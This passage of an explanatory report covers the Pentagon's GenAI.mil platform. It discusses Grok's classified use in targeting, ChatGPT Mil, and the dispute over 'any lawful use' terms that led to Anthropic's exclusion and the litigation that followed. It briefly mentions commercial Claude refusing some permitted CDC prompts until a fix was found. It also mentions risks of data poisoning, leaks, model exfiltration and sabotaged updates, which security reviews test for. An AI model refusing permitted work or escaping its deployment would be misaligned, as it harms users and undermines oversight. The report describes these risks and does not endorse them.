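On 15 March 2026, Warren wrote to Hegseth again, this time about Grok's access to classified systems. Warren (2026) made ten requests and set a deadline of 30 March. She asked for the agreement and the department's communications about it with Musk and xAI. She asked what would prevent leaks and data poisoning, and whether the Pentagon had required xAI to fix the problems that the NSA, the GSA and Johnson had raised. She also asked how the department would integrate Grok into classified and operational systems, what would stop it from contributing to targeting errors, and whether it had gone through the usual test and evaluation process.

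Her footnotes show that her evidence came almost entirely from the press. Her accounts of the NSA review, the data poisoning and Johnson's resignation all rely on The Wall Street Journal's article, so her letter is not independent confirmation of them. She cited Axios for the classified agreement and NBC News for the late addition of xAI. She also cited the BBC on another privacy problem, the appearance of hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations in Google search results in 2025.

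The press release accompanying the letter went a little further than its sources. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, linked Johnson's departure to how little attention his warnings about Grok received, whereas the Journal had described a broader frustration with how the department treated safety.

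Neither side appears to have published a reply. The Pentagon may have answered privately, as it said it does with such letters, but it has not publicly explained how it tested Grok.

### Grok on classified networks

Grok on GenAI.mil and Grok on classified networks are different projects, though critics often discuss them as one. Employees use Grok on GenAI.mil for unclassified work, where a mistake usually results in a bad document. The classified deployment comes under a separate agreement from February 2026 and includes support for targeting.

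The best evidence for the targeting work is a sworn statement in a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centers near Memphis, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on the company's side. According to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, CDAO head Cameron Stanley said in the statement, made for the government, that Grok was in use within Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program, which had previously used Claude. He said Maven's software had enabled US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. The Air Force Times quotes him calling this "a testament" to the efficiency that Grok made possible.

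Stanley credited Maven as a whole with the strikes and did not specify Grok's share. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing also did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. In October, xAI went further, telling an appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Fifth Circuit the Military Relies on Grok for Targeting* (2026). xAI was asking the court to pause the lawsuit, so it had a strong reason to stress the military's dependence on Grok.

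Warren's questions about targeting belong to this second deployment. Her questions about leaks and data poisoning apply to both.

### The Pentagon's case for Grok

The Pentagon's main argument is that it should not depend on one supplier. A department official told Vincent that adding models "prevents AI vendor lock" and keeps its options open. Lopez wrote that users could now get a "first, second and third opinion". The dispute with Anthropic strengthened the argument by showing that the department could suddenly lose a major vendor. This is a good reason to have several models, but not a reason to choose Grok in particular, since ChatGPT's arrival the same day was enough to end Google's monopoly on the platform.

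Officials also had reasons to want Grok in particular. xAI had agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. Musk had marketed Grok as an alternative to "woke AI", and Hegseth said in January that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke". Parnell called xAI "one of America's national champion frontier AI companies". According to the Journal's sources, officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. The lack of restraint that worries safety reviewers might help with that task, but it is a drawback for writing personnel guidance.

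Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in February that Grok and Claude were not "peers in performance" across the capabilities the department needed. Both companies' models have changed since then.

### Testing and use

The Pentagon announced the Level 5 accreditation of Grok for Government but has not published any tests of the model's accuracy, resistance to manipulation or readiness to follow harmful instructions. In September 2025, experts told DefenseScoop they doubted the department could do such testing, because it had cut its operational test office and might not have kept its responsible AI staff. Someone in government did run the tests of Grok that the Journal described, but the public knows of them only through leaks.

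Little is known about how people use Grok on GenAI.mil. Officials have given user counts only for the whole platform, not for Grok. SecureWorld's coverage of the launch said that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, when the job normally takes six to nine months. But the testimony describing this came earlier in the year, before Grok was available, so the result should be attributed to Gemini.

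## OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude: one admitted, one excluded

In December 2025, GenAI.mil's menu listed both ChatGPT and Claude as coming. Claude looked closer to ready because the Pentagon had cleared it for Level 5 data in June 2025, and some military users had been using a government version, Claude Gov, on other companies' platforms since March 2025. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit. ChatGPT went live on 31 August 2026, but Claude never did.

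### ChatGPT Mil

The Pentagon and OpenAI announced their partnership on 9 February 2026. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* promised ChatGPT to all three million personnel but gave no date. Work on a version that could handle CUI began only that month, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). In June, OpenAI was aiming to release it in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). The product, ChatGPT Mil, arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks behind that target.

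Security testing took up at least part of that time. A former defense official who had worked on such tests told Nextgov the process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment the model will run in, which includes finding enough computing power and tracking what each user may see. The NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. The official was describing the process in general, so this doesn't explain why ChatGPT missed its July date.

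ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file uploads, projects that group the files and conversations from a long piece of work, and custom GPTs, which are assistants users set up for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. A person familiar with OpenAI's work also told Vincent about an "Offline Search" feature that gives detailed citations and can take in new information when someone refreshes it. If it searches stored material, as the name suggests, its answers will be only as current as the last refresh.

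At launch, the model was version 5.4 Terra. The same person said that GPT-5.6 Terra, which they called OpenAI's latest frontier model, would reach the platform soon.

A defense official told Nextgov they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "more, like, text-based work". This is one person's preference, but it fits the Pentagon's plan to let people pick a model for each task.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

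Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over GenAI.mil. When they started discussing the platform in fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum later required a similar clause in every AI contract.

Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its public ones, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. During the talks, the company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but it kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

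These two bans had little to do with the office work people do on GenAI.mil, such as drafting memos and summarizing policies. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they didn't want to use the platform's models for combat. The surveillance ban could have mattered more, since some data about Americans is unclassified. But the Pentagon wanted the same rule everywhere, so the disagreement over weapons and surveillance kept Claude off GenAI.mil.

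Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". For example, a model could sort millions of purchased location records, far more than analysts could read, into profiles of individuals. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task where a mistake could kill people. Anthropic built and tested the model, so it is in a good position to judge its reliability.

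Senator Elizabeth Warren later made a similar point about the law in a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July 2026 (Warren, 2026). She wrote that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. If she is right, "any lawful use" allows some of what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

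Anthropic's position was hard to enforce. The company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut off a model once the military had deployed it. It would have learned of a breach only if someone told it. Its approach to exceptions was also awkward. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the lines. If so, a commander in the middle of an attack might have had to wait for the company's permission.

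The Pentagon mainly argued that a vendor should not decide how the military uses AI. Congress can change the law and voters can replace the people who apply it, but neither controls a vendor's terms. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Officials also pointed to an Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but the episode helps explain why officials worried about relying on Anthropic.

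The Pentagon also argued that the limits were unnecessary because legislation or military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. This argument is weaker because the department can change its own policies. Its directive on autonomous weapons, which Warren quotes, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That sentence doesn't define "appropriate", and a later secretary could rewrite the directive.

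A vendor's ban on a use matters most when the use is legal or lawyers disagree about whether it is, which is also when the Pentagon least wants a company to have a say. When the law clearly forbids a use, the ban adds fairly little, though it gives the company grounds to complain under the contract and may make officials more careful.

### What the other vendors agreed to

OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted some version of the clause. Public information about the terms comes mainly from company statements and press reports, and mostly concerns classified networks. The table compares those terms with Anthropic's before the dispute.

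| Vendor and network | Permitted use | Stated limits | Vendor's say over use | Technical safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GenAI.mil | "All lawful uses" | None in the announcement | Not mentioned | Safeguards in the model and the platform | OpenAI |
| Google on classified networks | "Any lawful government purpose" | Domestic mass surveillance; autonomous weapons without proper human oversight | No veto | Google must adjust settings and filters on request | Urwin |
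| OpenAI and xAI on classified networks | Similar to Google's | Similar to Google's | Similar to Google's | Similar to Google's | Urwin |
| Anthropic's earlier military terms | Many intelligence and cyber uses | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | A contractual ban, but no view of actual use | Monitoring that Anthropic couldn't access | California court |

The Google terms come from a report in The Information, as summarized in *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026). Google confirmed that the contract exists but not what is in it. Urwin describes the OpenAI and xAI language only as similar, so the third row is less certain than the second. Google's and xAI's announcements about GenAI.mil itself cover features and security but do not set out a usage clause.

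Google's reported limits cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was apparently willing to mention both in a contract, as long as the vendor couldn't block a use that the government considered lawful. A Google spokeswoman said the company remained committed to the view that AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Without a veto, however, Google would have to rely on the Pentagon to decide what counts as mass surveillance or appropriate oversight.

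A model's technical safeguards can make it refuse a request that the contract allows. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. Google is reportedly required to adjust its filters, which would let the government deal with such refusals. OpenAI says its safeguards on GenAI.mil support all lawful uses, but doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if one of them blocks a lawful request.

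In an internal memo that The Information obtained, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal for classified work "safety theater". OpenAI had just won business from the Pentagon as his own company, Anthropic, lost it, so his judgment needs support from the contract itself.

Some employees of the companies that signed sided with Anthropic. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting it, and Urwin reports that more than 600 Google employees urged their chief executive to reject classified military work.

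### The agreements of 1 May 2026

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Four develop AI models: Google, OpenAI, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The others were the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so these agreements don't govern it. The announcement described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gave almost no other terms, as Warren complained in her July letter.

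Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July. She asked whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since 28 February, and how xAI's differed from those it had accepted earlier that month. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower language that it hadn't offered Anthropic. If Google got limits that Anthropic had been refused, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic as much as to its terms. But Anthropic wanted stronger limits than its rivals did if it turned down the same language they accepted.

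Her letter also cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted several suppliers. Both can be true, since having other vendors gives a buyer more power in negotiations.

### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

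The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. He signed a formal determination on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. But the negotiations hadn't quite ended. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

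Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from contracts for national security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 grants a similar power in section 4713 of Title 41. Companies challenge exclusions under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore sued in both Washington and California on 9 March.

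In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March and ruled against it permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the law Hegseth had used to make it.

Lin's reasons included how the Pentagon had built its case. Its rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although department rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. In court, the government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then moved away from that claim and argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new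 model before using it. She also cited reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June.

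On 25 September, the court upheld it 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it, because the circuit had reversed rulings that favored the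 executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on separate designations under separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief. The D.C. Circuit doesn't have to follow Lin's decision, and its own ruling doesn't cancel hers. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, but it can't enforce the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. A defense contractor can use Claude for its civilian customers but not for its Pentagon work.

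The two rulings are harder to reconcile in their reasoning than in their results. Anthropic told both courts that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. Lin agreed, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution. The disagreement gives the full D.C. Circuit a reason, but no obligation, to rehear the case.

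In July, Congress was considering a defense bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### What GenAI.mil users lost

Claude was never live on GenAI.mil, so nobody there had to rebuild an agent or move files when the Pentagon excluded it. The exclusion disrupted work for people who used Claude through other military systems. Claude already had Level 5 clearance when GenAI.mil opened, while ChatGPT's CUI version was still months from completion. If Anthropic and the Pentagon had agreed on terms, Claude might have given GenAI.mil users an alternative to Gemini well before 31 August, although it would still have needed testing on the platform.

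The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the models on GenAI.mil users' tasks, so it is difficult to say how much better their work would have been with Claude. Hegseth credited Claude with "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, three days before he announced its exclusion. The loss is probably smaller now that users can choose among three vendors.

A win for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit would not by itself put Claude on GenAI.mil. In her March order, Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon didn't have to use Anthropic's products and could lawfully move to other providers. She repeated in August that it could choose its own vendor. Anthropic would need a contract, and the Pentagon still wants the "any lawful use" clause in it.
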